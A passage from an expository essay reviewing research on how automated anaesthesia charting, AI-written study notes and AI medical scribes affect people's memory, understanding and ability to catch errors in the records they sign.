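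A gap of 36 points is just over two of the six sounds. The anaesthetists who wrote by hand detected 3.4 sounds on average, so the experiment could reliably have shown a difference only if those with the automatic system had detected about 1.3 or fewer. The generation effect is usually about 0.4 standard deviations. A loss of that size would be about 13 points, which a hospital would presumably want to know about, but the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

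The two averages were identical partly by luck, so they are not especially strong evidence that nothing changed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 30 points in favour of handwriting to about 30 points in favour of the computer, which rules out a large loss of vigilance but not a moderate one. The fall in workload was detectable because it was large, about one standard deviation. An experiment of this size will tend to detect a new system's large benefits but miss its modest harms.

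The anaesthetists' training could also have hidden a loss of situation awareness from automatic charting. Junior staff at the hospital learned on the automatic system, and those in the handwriting group had to practise on paper for the study. The unfamiliar chart may have raised their workload and distracted them from the suction sounds. Anaesthetists who had written charts for years might have done better.

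Davis had collected a much larger sample of nurse anaesthetists at four hospitals in Virginia, two with automatic records and two with handwritten ones. During a stable part of an operation, the participants turned away from the monitors and recalled ten values from the case, mostly the highest and lowest readings of the past half hour. The journal version, *Anesthesia recordkeeping* (Davis, Green and colleagues, 2012), reports no significant difference between automatic and handwritten records on any of the ten values among 214 participants.

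This is better evidence against a large loss of memory, but it has its own problems. Each hospital used only one kind of record, so differences between hospitals could have masked an effect. Some people completed more than one of the 214 surveys, since one hospital supplied 64 from a staff of 41. Davis also compared average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out. A routine check found no significant difference in the spread of errors, which is more reassuring than the averages. Still, this was another test of memory for numbers, taken only when nothing was going wrong.

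### What staff thought

Anaesthetists who use these systems disagree about how they affect attention. *Anaesthesia personnels’ perspectives on digital anaesthesia information management systems* (Leonardsen, Bruun and Valeberg, 2022) reports interviews with nine anaesthetists and nine nurse anaesthetists at three Norwegian hospitals that had recently switched from paper. Ten of the 18 believed the system made them less vigilant. Four said it let them focus more on the patient, though some of the four also had complaints.

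Critics of the system gave different reasons from Noel's. They complained that it gave them too much to do, and nobody quoted in the study complained of losing track of a patient because the computer wrote down the blood pressure. They said nurses were "tied up" with typing, particularly while putting patients to sleep and waking them, and that short operations left hardly any time for anything else. One nurse anaesthetist who preferred the system said that during major trauma cases, when her team still used paper, writing down the values took almost all of one person's attention. Both groups thought clerical work distracts from the patient, but they disagreed about which kind of record involved more of it.

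The system also changed roles in many teams, with the nurse looking after the computer while the doctor looked after the patient. One doctor worried that nurses were losing practical skills as a result. Another liked being able to follow several operations from a distance. Following operations remotely is a larger change than any the experiments tested, because the doctor gives up contact with the patient as well as the charting.

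These are the opinions of people whose managers selected them for interview, and they cannot establish whether vigilance fell. But the interviews do cover things that a 45-minute simulation leaves out. For instance, the Norwegian system broke down quite often, and staff then had to return to paper, which their less experienced colleagues had never learned to use.

### Copying measurements and composing an account

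All these systems only copied data into a log. When the monitor showed a blood pressure of 85, the computer entered 85, and anyone could check the entry against the monitor. The anaesthetist wrote any explanation in the record, which meant deciding which events belonged in the account, how they were connected and what explained them. For example, an anaesthetist who writes that the pressure fell because the patient bled after the surgeon released the tourniquet has had to work out the cause. In Hong Kong, people with the automatic system still spent a quarter of their working time on the record.

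However, anaesthetists who filled in charts by hand did not simply copy down the readings. In 1977 Zollinger and colleagues compared handwritten and computer records for 100 patients and found major discrepancies in 43 per cent of them, partly because the doctors tended to smooth out sudden changes. In a similar comparison by Cook and colleagues in 1989, the computer record showed a higher peak blood pressure than the handwritten one in 42 of 46 operations. Some of these differences may have reflected good judgement, since an anaesthetist can leave out a reading she knows to be false, but others were probably due to poor memory or vanity. Three of the Norwegian interviewees said that people used to "embellish" paper records, and one recalled colleagues entering a higher blood pressure than the patient had had.

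The automatic systems removed a little judgement along with the copying, but the anaesthetist could still exercise it because she saw the same readings on the monitor and had to decide whether to treat the patient. None of the researchers put false readings into the automatic record to see whether she would catch them. They used suction sounds and blocked earpieces to test whether people noticed a change around the patient, which is only part of what a supervisor needs to correct a machine.

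Even if copying readings did little for anaesthetists' awareness, composing notes might do more. An AI scribe decides what to include in a doctor's notes and how to explain it, decisions that anaesthetists still made themselves when their charts were filled in automatically.

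## Students whose notes were written by AI

A student taking notes decides what matters in a lecture or textbook and puts it in her own words. Her notes resemble a supervisor's shift report more closely than a flight strip or an anaesthetic chart does. Researchers have recently given some of this work to AI and then tested what students understood.

A student in a lecture has no influence over what happens in front of her, unlike a controller or an anaesthetist, and taking notes may be the only active thing she does. In these respects she resembles the supervisor of an automated plant.

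### Note-taking before AI

Educational psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s about how much taking notes helps students learn, apart from giving them something to revise from. In the best-known recent study, Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) showed students video lectures and found that those who took notes by hand did better on conceptual questions than those who typed. Typists can copy more of what a lecturer says, whereas people writing by hand have to condense it, so the result looked like evidence that students learn more from composing notes than from copying.

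Later researchers could not reliably reproduce the 2014 finding that students who typed their notes did worse on a quiz than those who wrote by hand. In *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, Urry, Crittle and colleagues (2021) repeated the first of the 2014 experiments with 142 participants. The typists again wrote more words and copied more of them verbatim, but they did no worse on the quiz. Urry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pooled eight similar studies. People with longer notes tended to score higher and those who copied more tended to score lower, though the link with copying was not robust in the new data.

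Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson (2019), in *How Much Mightier Is the Pen than the Keyboard for Note-Taking?*, added a group who took no notes, and even this group's scores did not differ consistently from the others'. This challenges the encoding function more seriously than the doubts about handwriting do. Handwriters and typists both compose their notes to some extent, so similar scores between them are little evidence about the effect of giving up notes altogether. But if people who write nothing understand a lecture equally well, students may lose little by having AI write their notes. This was only one experiment, though, and the dispute over handwriting continues. A conference poster by Therriault (2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Flanigan and colleagues that favoured longhand.

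### Three amounts of help with a lecture

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, varied how much of the note-writing AI did. They recruited 30 University of Michigan students who had said they found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three lectures on large language models, about ten minutes each, and typed notes next to a panel of AI-written text. Students could drag text from the panel into their notes, edit it or ignore it.

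The panel showed a running transcript for one lecture, a short summary roughly every 15 seconds for another, and finished notes, organised by topic, every minute or two for another. The order varied from student to student, and nobody could pause or replay a lecture.

After each lecture, the students answered two multiple-choice and three open questions without their notes. They then had five minutes to revise their answers using their notes. The first answers depend mainly on how well note-taking helped students remember the lecture (the encoding function of notes), and the revised answers also depend on how useful the notes are as a record (the storage function).

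| | Transcript | Summary blocks | Finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | 11.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Score after consulting notes | 13.3 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Overall mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| "Writing notes myself took a lot of effort" (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| "Reading the AI's notes improved my understanding" (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Students with summary blocks scored significantly higher than the others in both rounds. Students with finished notes scored lowest in both, but the gap between them and students with the transcript was smaller and less certain, and it was not significant once everyone had opened their notes.

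Students whose notes were written by AI gained surprisingly little from consulting them. Their notes were by far the longest, at about 300 words compared with 170 for students with summary blocks, but consulting them raised scores by less than two points. Even then, they scored lower than students with summary blocks had scored from memory. One student had counted on using the notes to answer the questions but could not remember where anything was in them. A supervisor who plans to look things up in an AI's report when she needs them may have the same problem. This evidence is limited, because the students had only five minutes and were revising answers they had already given. Finished notes might help more with an exam a month later, as some of the students expected.

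The students nevertheless rated the finished notes highest for quality, enjoyment and future use, although only the differences from the transcript were statistically significant. They were also most inclined to say that reading the AI's text had improved their understanding when they had the finished notes, the condition in which they understood least. Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between conditions, but writing and reading notes took less effort with the finished notes than with the transcript.

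Chen and colleagues think the summary blocks worked because students still had to select and arrange them. The editing records fit this explanation, as students changed 40 per cent of the summary blocks they put in their notes but only 8 per cent of the points they took from finished notes.

Two details complicate the explanation. Students typed roughly the same number of words themselves in every condition, so the finished notes did not, on average, stop them writing, and ten of those given finished notes ignored the AI and wrote everything themselves. The notes also arrived late. A student reading about a point the lecturer had made a minute earlier was probably not listening to the next one, which may explain some of the loss. A supervisor who receives the AI's report at the end of her shift would not have that problem.

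The closed-book gap between summary blocks and finished notes is more than one standard deviation, nearly three times the usual generation effect. This is probably an overestimate, since the study had only 30 students and five questions per lecture.

Chen and colleagues included no condition without AI, reasoning that students could always ignore the panel. The transcript condition is fairly close to one, since 19 students wrote all their own notes in it. But some found the transcript distracting and might have done better without it. The experiment therefore shows that summary blocks worked better than finished notes, but not whether they work better than ordinary note-taking.

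The study also does not show whether any of the students would have caught an error. The researchers checked the AI's summaries and notes against the lectures beforehand, so trusting them completely did students no harm. A few students still used the search function to check the AI. One looked up a concept, was disappointed by the answer and trusted the system less afterwards.

### Pupils with a notepad, a chatbot or both

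A much larger experiment, reported by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, did include people who took notes without AI. The researchers worked with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England and analysed results from 344 after exclusions. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. The AI was a chatbot, running on the early model GPT-3.5, that answered questions about the text but did not write notes.

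Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two short history passages, one about apartheid and the other about the Cuban missile crisis. For one passage, all of them used the chatbot without taking notes. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 took notes and had the chatbot as well. Nobody told them a test was coming. Three days later they answered 22 questions on each passage.

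Pupils remembered more when they had taken notes. On questions about facts in the text, the first group averaged 10.8 points out of 20 for the passage they had taken notes on and 8.8 for the one they had studied with the chatbot. On comprehension questions, which required them to connect ideas, the averages were 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12. In standard deviations of the differences between each pupil's two scores, the effect sizes were 0.44 for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall, where pupils wrote down whatever they could remember. In the group that combined notes with the chatbot, the advantage over the chatbot alone was much smaller, at 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for comprehension, with none for free recall.

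Each pupil served as their own comparison, so the study can reliably compare note-taking with using the chatbot, and doing both with using the chatbot alone. It is less reliable on whether adding a chatbot to note-taking does harm, because that comparison is between different pupils. Taking notes alone had a larger advantage over the chatbot than combining the two did, but Kreijkes and colleagues advise caution about this result.

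The experiment also cannot show that the chatbot made pupils worse at learning, because no group simply read the passage. The researchers had too few pupils to add such a group and assumed that almost any activity would beat passive reading. That may be right, but the results of the students who took no notes in the experiment by Morehead and her colleagues give reason to doubt it.

The pupils who had both tools come closest to using AI-written notes, because many of them copied from the chatbot. In about a quarter of their notepads, more than 70 per cent of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's answers, and in 16 per cent of the notepads, more than 90 per cent did. This copying may be why their notes helped them so little, and it suggests that people who are given a place to write will not necessarily write in their own words.

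The chatbot's poor results may understate what pupils learned from it, because the test covered only the passage. Nearly half of the 4,929 messages pupils sent it asked for background or explanation beyond the passage, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. Similarly, a supervisor's curiosity about how a machine works could help her understand a fault, but she would still need another way to find out what the machine did last night.

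Pupils again tended to prefer the method on which they scored lower. In the group that tried each tool separately, 42 per cent preferred the chatbot and 27 per cent preferred taking notes, and on average they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text. Pupils questioned the chatbot's trustworthiness in only six of all their messages. This suggests that very few were looking for errors, but it does not measure how well they would have caught them, because Kreijkes and colleagues planted none and did not count those the chatbot made.

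### Readers who did no worse

Not every experiment of this kind found a loss. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) asked 32 adults to read six documents of about 500 words and attach three notes to each. The notes ranged from summaries written entirely by AI to comments the readers wrote alone. The types in between were AI summaries with blanks to fill in, answers to the reader's own questions, practice questions, and comments on which the AI gave feedback.

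Two hours later, the readers had one minute to answer six questions about each document from memory. The median score was four with AI summaries and five with every other kind of note, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). That alone would be weak reassurance, since scores were lower with AI summaries and the sample was small. But Joshi and Vogel were surprised and ran further experiments, one with a 24-hour delay and another with graduate-level texts and a finer scoring scale. They found no significant differences in those either.

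One likely reason is that the readers did most of the same work in every condition. They had as long as they liked with the document, and they always chose which passages to annotate before the AI wrote anything. Chen's students had to follow a lecture at the lecturer's speed, so attention to the notes left less for the lecture.

In a separate experiment, Joshi and Vogel let the AI choose the passages too. It tended to pick them from the beginning of the document, while readers spread their choices more evenly. This made no significant difference to comprehension, but one participant thought that generating every summary at once would "encourage users not to actually read the document for themselves". A supervisor under time pressure might well read the summaries instead of the document.

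In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) compared AI-written study guides with rereading a passage. People who had already read the passage did no better on the test after reviewing a study guide than after rereading, though they enjoyed the guide more. A version with blanks to fill in raised scores only on questions that matched the blanks. This version also made people less overconfident about how well they had understood the passage. Less overconfidence could help a supervisor even if she understands no more, because knowing that her grasp of a shift is poor gives her a reason to check what happened.

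### Forgetting who wrote what

Even a supervisor who understands a report needs to remember which statements she established herself and which she took from the AI's draft, so that she can check the AI's statements. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of memory in 184 adults in Britain and the United States.

The participants listed five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and had to take their ideas from a chatbot for the other half. Then they expanded each idea into a sentence, again alternating between writing it alone and copying it from the chatbot. About six days later they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they said whether they had worked on it and, if so, whether the idea and the wording were their own or produced with AI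 support.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Recognised the sentence | Right about who supplied the idea | Right about who wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. The first column of percentages seems to show the generation effect, since people recognised fewer of the sentences when the chatbot had supplied everything.

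When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants correctly identified the source of the idea only 38 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They tended to remember the chatbot's ideas as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, but in this condition it was not a useful guide to whether they were right.

Something similar could easily happen with a shift report. Suppose an AI draft wrongly attributes a stoppage to a blocked filter, and the supervisor rewrites the paragraph in her own words without inspecting the filter. A week later the line stops again. If she remembers the filter as her own diagnosis, she has no reason to doubt it, and she may tell a colleague that she found the problem herself, making the AI's mistake look as if a person had confirmed it.

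Participants also claimed to have worked on 39 per cent of the new sentences that dealt with a familiar problem, although Zindulka and colleagues had made these sentences distinctive and thought this would make them relatively easy to reject. A supervisor who approves dozens of similar reports a month might likewise believe that she has already looked into a fault when she has only seen others like it. She could make this mistake without AI, but a rising number of AI-written reports would give her more chances to make it.

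The experiment tested participants' memory of authorship and did not ask whether they had verified anything. Participants also had no particular reason to care where an idea about ocean plastic came from, while a supervisor may well remember going to inspect a valve. Zindulka and colleagues did not test summarising or work that the AI does alone, though they expect people to remember less of the latter. They advise recording who contributed what instead of relying on memory. For a supervisor, that would mean keeping a log of what she has checked.

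Their results are also in some tension with those of Chen and colleagues. Arranging and rewriting AI-written summary blocks gave students the best understanding, but this kind of mixed human and AI work also confused people most about sources. A supervisor who edits the AI's draft thoroughly might understand the shift better but be less sure which parts of the report she can vouch for. No one has measured both effects in the same people.

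### From students to working supervisors

Composing notes is likely to help an experienced supervisor less than a student who is new to the material. The supervisor is already familiar with it, and the studies of air traffic controllers suggested that people remember more of what they hear about their own field. Composing notes may be more helpful to a new colleague who has never written a shift report and is still learning how the plant behaves.

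On the other hand, all the students heard the whole lecture or had the whole passage to read, whoever wrote the notes. Klopukh's finding that a study guide is no worse than rereading applies to people who have already read the text once. A supervisor who spends the shift in meetings and then opens the AI's report has nothing to compare it with, and none of these experiments put anyone in that position.

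The tests also covered only part of situation awareness. The comprehension questions correspond at most to the second of Endsley's three levels, because a lecture does not change after it ends and students had nothing to predict. The questions also gave students cues that a supervisor does not get. A student asked for two causes of a crisis knows there is something to remember, but if a report leaves out a valve, no one asks the supervisor about it.

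People's liking for AI assistance is probably the finding that transfers most easily to supervisors. Chen's students gave their best ratings to the notes they learned least from, and more of Kreijkes's pupils preferred the chatbot to the notepad, although the notepad helped them more. Joshi and Vogel's readers generally ranked the kinds of note in which AI did more above those they had to write themselves, although the AI's help did them little or no harm. If supervisors are similar, their satisfaction with an AI-written report is poor evidence that they have understood the shift. Supervisors do have a motive that the students lacked, because they answer for what they sign, but whether this makes them read more carefully is an open question.

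None of the researchers tested whether people catch errors. Chen and colleagues could easily have done so by leaving one false statement in each set of notes and counting how many students noticed it under each condition. Doctors who use AI scribes have to catch errors whenever they sign a note, but they have an advantage over students in a lecture because they took part in the conversation that the note describes.

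## Doctors whose notes are written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note from it. About 40 per cent of general practitioners in the United Kingdom say they use one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. These doctors still ask the questions, examine the patient and decide on the treatment. They used to write the note themselves, usually by typing during the consultation or soon afterwards, but now they edit a draft and sign it.

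### From recording to signature

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed consultations at general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. The doctor asks for the patient's consent and starts recording on her computer or phone. She types little during the conversation. The software separates the speakers' voices and converts the speech to text, and a large language model condenses the text into a note. This takes about a minute for a 15-minute consultation, according to Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*. Once the patient has left, the doctor stops the recording, reads the draft, corrects it and files it. With some products, she has to paste the note into the patient's record.

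The recording and the transcript are logs, and the note is a report. Errors can enter when the software transcribes the speech or when it summarises the transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by Dutch-speaking cardiologists, describes a scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means "plant care". Doctors are likely to notice an error this obvious before they sign the note.

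Mistakes in an AI scribe's summary can look sensible. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. One found that the scribe had turned a patient's passing remark about heartburn into the main diagnosis. Another had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. The note left out the cancer, which neither had mentioned because both already knew about it.

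### The case for writing the note

In 1968 the American physician Lawrence Weed introduced a format for medical notes that many doctors still use. It has four headings: what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, what she thinks is wrong (the assessment) and what she will do about it (the plan). To fill them in, she has to select a few facts from a long conversation, arrange them logically and commit to an explanation.

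Suppose a patient complains of tiredness, gets breathless on the stairs and started a new tablet last month. A doctor who writes the assessment herself has to decide whether the tiredness is linked to the breathlessness, which might suggest anaemia or heart failure, or is a side effect of the tablet. If the AI scribe's draft already says "fatigue, probably due to medication", she can agree without considering whether the tiredness and breathlessness are linked.

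Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write that a doctor who summarises her thoughts is setting priorities and testing hypotheses as she goes, and they call the note "a cognitive artifact that supports clinical reasoning". Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, add that composing a note takes slow, effortful thought, whereas a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly, and they cite the generation effect as support. Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, list reminding the doctor of her own reasoning as the first of a note's four aims. They suggest that writing in her own style leaves a "cognitive imprint", which may be fainter when another person or an AI writes the note.

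The emergency physician Helen Ouyang extended the argument to listening in a 2026 essay for the *New York Times*. She worries that a doctor who doesn't have to tell the patient's story later may stop putting it together in her head as she listens. Spencer Dorn, a professor of medicine, discusses the essay in The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?*. He shares some of this concern but points out that electronic records had already filled notes with bloated and illogical text before AI arrived. A doctor who used to assemble her notes from templates and pasted paragraphs has less of this thinking to lose when AI writes them.

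A more basic objection is that doctors may have finished most of their reasoning before the note begins. Before a patient leaves, the doctor usually has to say what she thinks is wrong and what to do about it. Scribes can encourage doctors to explain their reasoning aloud, because the software can only use what someone says. One of the Toronto doctors had begun explaining the reasons for recommendations during the visit so that the scribe would capture them. In the Midlands, some doctors felt that speaking their reasoning aloud made it clearer, though others found it artificial, and one felt "a bit more robotic". These doctors now do some of the composing in conversation instead of at the keyboard. Speaking may help memory just as much as writing, since the students in the original generation experiments said their answers aloud.

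The argument for doctors writing their own notes is therefore strongest for trainees and for doctors who have not yet made up their minds when the patient leaves. Raka and colleagues and Chen, Leung and Bajra warn of "never-skilling", in which students who start with AI drafts never learn to reason through a case on paper. Even if these students remembered their patients well, they might later be poor at catching errors because they would not know what a sound assessment looks like.

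### The case for looking at the patient

Typing during a consultation takes a doctor's attention away from the patient. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said that a scribe helped them listen and engage, and two said they noticed more of their patients' expressions and movements. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians said their scribe prevented the mistakes people make when they listen and take notes at the same time.

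*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Dubai in which psychiatrists interviewed trained actors, sometimes typing their own notes and sometimes using a scribe. One actor, playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at her dress as part of the role. She said that psychiatrists with the scribe noticed as soon as she started, but when they were typing she "had to pick a lot more".

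If this is right, a doctor with a scribe perceives more (the first level of Endsley's model of situation awareness), even if she comprehends somewhat less (the second level). But the evidence is one actor's memory of a few interviews, and the actor knew which psychiatrists were typing. Nobody timed how long the psychiatrists took to notice. The psychiatrists were also using a scribe for the first time and may have been more attentive than usual.

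Typing the note also helps doctors notice what they have missed during the visit. One Toronto doctor used to glance at the half-written note and wonder, "Why does my note look so short?" A short note meant that the doctor still had questions to ask. With a scribe, the doctor might not discover the gap until the patient had gone home. The Dubai scribe partly made up for this by marking topics that a psychiatrist had not covered, such as the patient's criminal history. But the marks appeared in the draft note, so they would help only if the psychiatrist read it before the patient left.

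### What doctors say they remember

Five of the 17 Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well since they had started using a scribe. One used to read last month's note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. The doctor wondered whether the cause was the notes' layout or not having written them.

Those two explanations match the storage and encoding functions of notes, and the interviews cannot separate them. There is some evidence for the first from a general practitioner in the Midlands, who said it took five minutes to read what had happened at the last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the doctor's own brief notes. A few other Midlands users said that reading an AI summary did not bring the consultation back as their own notes did, which sounds more like a loss of encoding.

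A 2026 review led by Lucas Seuren reached similar conclusions, according to the University of Edinburgh's page summarising it. According to the review, writing notes by hand helps doctors to reason and to reflect on what patients say, and some doctors with scribes report not recognising their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next visit. Only 13 of the 27 articles it covers are empirical studies (Medical Economics, 2026). Seuren also worked on the Midlands study, so the two are not fully independent.

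Other doctors have had the opposite experience. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians said they used the scribe's notes to recall visits in more detail than they would have written down themselves. Both reports could be true, since a doctor may remember less of a visit unaided and still learn more about it from the notes.

What a doctor remembers of a visit unaided matters most for catching errors, because she needs it to judge the scribe's note. A Toronto doctor described having to remember what the scribe had left out and what it had wrongly put in until there was time to correct the note, possibly at the end of the day. Another sometimes could not tell whether the scribe had invented a statement or the patient had said it and the doctor had missed it.

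### What the trials measured

The largest randomised trial so far mostly tested whether scribes make doctors' work easier. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports on a two-month trial in which 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties were randomly assigned to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 per cent less, which was not a statistically significant difference. Scores for burnout and workload improved with both scribes, though not every improvement was significant. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits, so these averages include many notes that they wrote themselves.

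The trial assessed accuracy by asking doctors how often they came across clinically significant mistakes, and the average answer was close to "occasionally". The trial did not test what doctors remembered or how many errors they caught.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) looked at errors more closely in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. For each type of error they found, they rated how much harm it might do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

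| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors that worried the doctors, but 19 of them, or 5.3 per cent, had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Another included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and a third left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of those errors remained after the doctor signed the note.

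The doctors rated drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours afterwards. This is close to a test of how well doctors check a draft against memory, but there was no independent list of errors to compare their ratings with. An error counted only if the doctor noticed it, so the figures leave out any that doctors missed. The 31 doctors were also volunteers who knew they were looking for mistakes.

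The software company's data on editing do not fill this gap. Doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of notes untouched, which need not mean they were careless, since many of the drafts were good enough to leave alone. Heavy editing does not mean that a doctor found errors, either. Ear, nose and throat specialists reported no concerns in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they typically changed a third of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing data, presumably to correct the style.

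An outside audit gives some idea of what doctors might be missing. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on how strict a standard the auditors applied. In one case, a doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the scribes recorded it as given.

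Subtracting the errors that doctors reported at Davis from those that the auditors found would not reliably show how many errors doctors miss, because the scribes, the patients and the definitions of an error all differed. The two studies did count omissions in the same way, and their results roughly agree. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 per cent of notes, compared with 18 per cent at Davis. This is mildly reassuring about doctors' ability to spot omissions, although it could easily be a coincidence.

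AI scribes have probably improved since the Davis doctors rated the drafts in 2024. Fewer errors would mean less harm overall, but a doctor who has signed a hundred good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### Students who wrote their own note first

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (2026) describes a Yale study of how AI notes affect people who have already written their own. In an exam, 104 first-year medical students each interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then had 48 hours to write a note. Afterwards, 47 volunteers received a scribe's note on the same interview and wrote a second version of their own note, using whatever they thought useful from the scribe's. Older students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

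Nine of the ten scores hardly changed, but the score for the chief complaint, the opening line that gives the reason for the visit, got worse. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from three to seven. A good chief complaint includes how long the symptoms have lasted, but only eight of the 47 AI notes gave the duration in that section. Some students had apparently included the duration themselves and then removed it to match the AI's shorter version.

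The change was small and borderline significant (p = 0.05), and with ten scores to compare, one such result could be chance. If the change is real, it is a worrying error for a supervisor to make. These students had talked to the patient and written down the fact themselves, but they still adopted the AI's omission, even though 55 per cent of them agreed that the AI's note left out important details.

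Of the 12 students with the weakest first notes, nine improved with the AI's help, while eight of the 12 with the strongest got worse. Random variation in the scores would produce much the same pattern, because very high and very low scores tend to be less extreme the second time, so these results do not by themselves show that AI pulls everyone towards the middle.

The Yale researchers think the AI note had so little effect because the students had to form their own view first. That is plausible, but the study had no group of students who started from the AI's draft, as most doctors with a scribe do, so it cannot show whether writing first protected anyone.

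### Dictation and human scribes

Long before AI, doctors handed over the typing by dictating, but they still composed the text. A hospital doctor in the Midlands study described dictating a letter as "the process of thinking about the facts", remembering the case and distilling it into a narrative. Dictation therefore keeps nearly all the claimed benefits of writing. It also makes checking easier, because the doctor chose the words and can recognise when the transcript has different ones.

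Human scribes are a closer precedent. They sit in on the consultation and write the note, which the doctor signs. Like AI scribes, they take over selecting and ordering the note's contents, as well as typing. But a human scribe can ask what the doctor meant and see where the patient is pointing.

Comparisons of human and AI scribes have concentrated on time and quality. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits, in which notes on adults were about equally good with either kind of scribe, but notes on children were worse with AI. Doctors wrote considerably more of the note themselves when they had an AI scribe. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* reports another comparison, in which 18 people and 11 AI tools wrote notes from recordings of five standard cases. Raters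 who did not know the source preferred the human notes in every case. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

On this evidence, doctors with human scribes handed over at least as much of the writing as doctors with AI scribes do. How well they remembered their patients would be a good guide to how AI scribes might affect doctors' memory, but these comparisons did not measure it.

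### What the signature has to guarantee

Health authorities mostly deal with scribe errors by making the doctor responsible for catching them. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. The clearest point of agreement among those 13 is that the AI's text is only a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires the clinician to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and stop anyone from sharing it. An English hospital trust promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes".

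Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction", by analogy with a legal fiction. Everybody treats the doctor's signature as the moment when a machine's output becomes a reliable record, whether or not she was in a position to make it reliable. The term doesn't imply that anyone is lying. The documents warn the doctor about invented diagnoses, missing treatments, "does" in place of "does not", and automation bias. Few of them say how long a proper review should take or how a clinic should find the time. The documents also leave open whether she should check the draft against her memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient.

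Some rules that sensibly protect privacy also make notes harder to check. NHS Scotland says that software should automatically delete patients' data from a session unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep it, and Manitoba's health authority tells clinics to keep it for 30 days. Once the recording and transcript are gone, a doctor who doubts something in a note can check it only against her own memory and the patient's.

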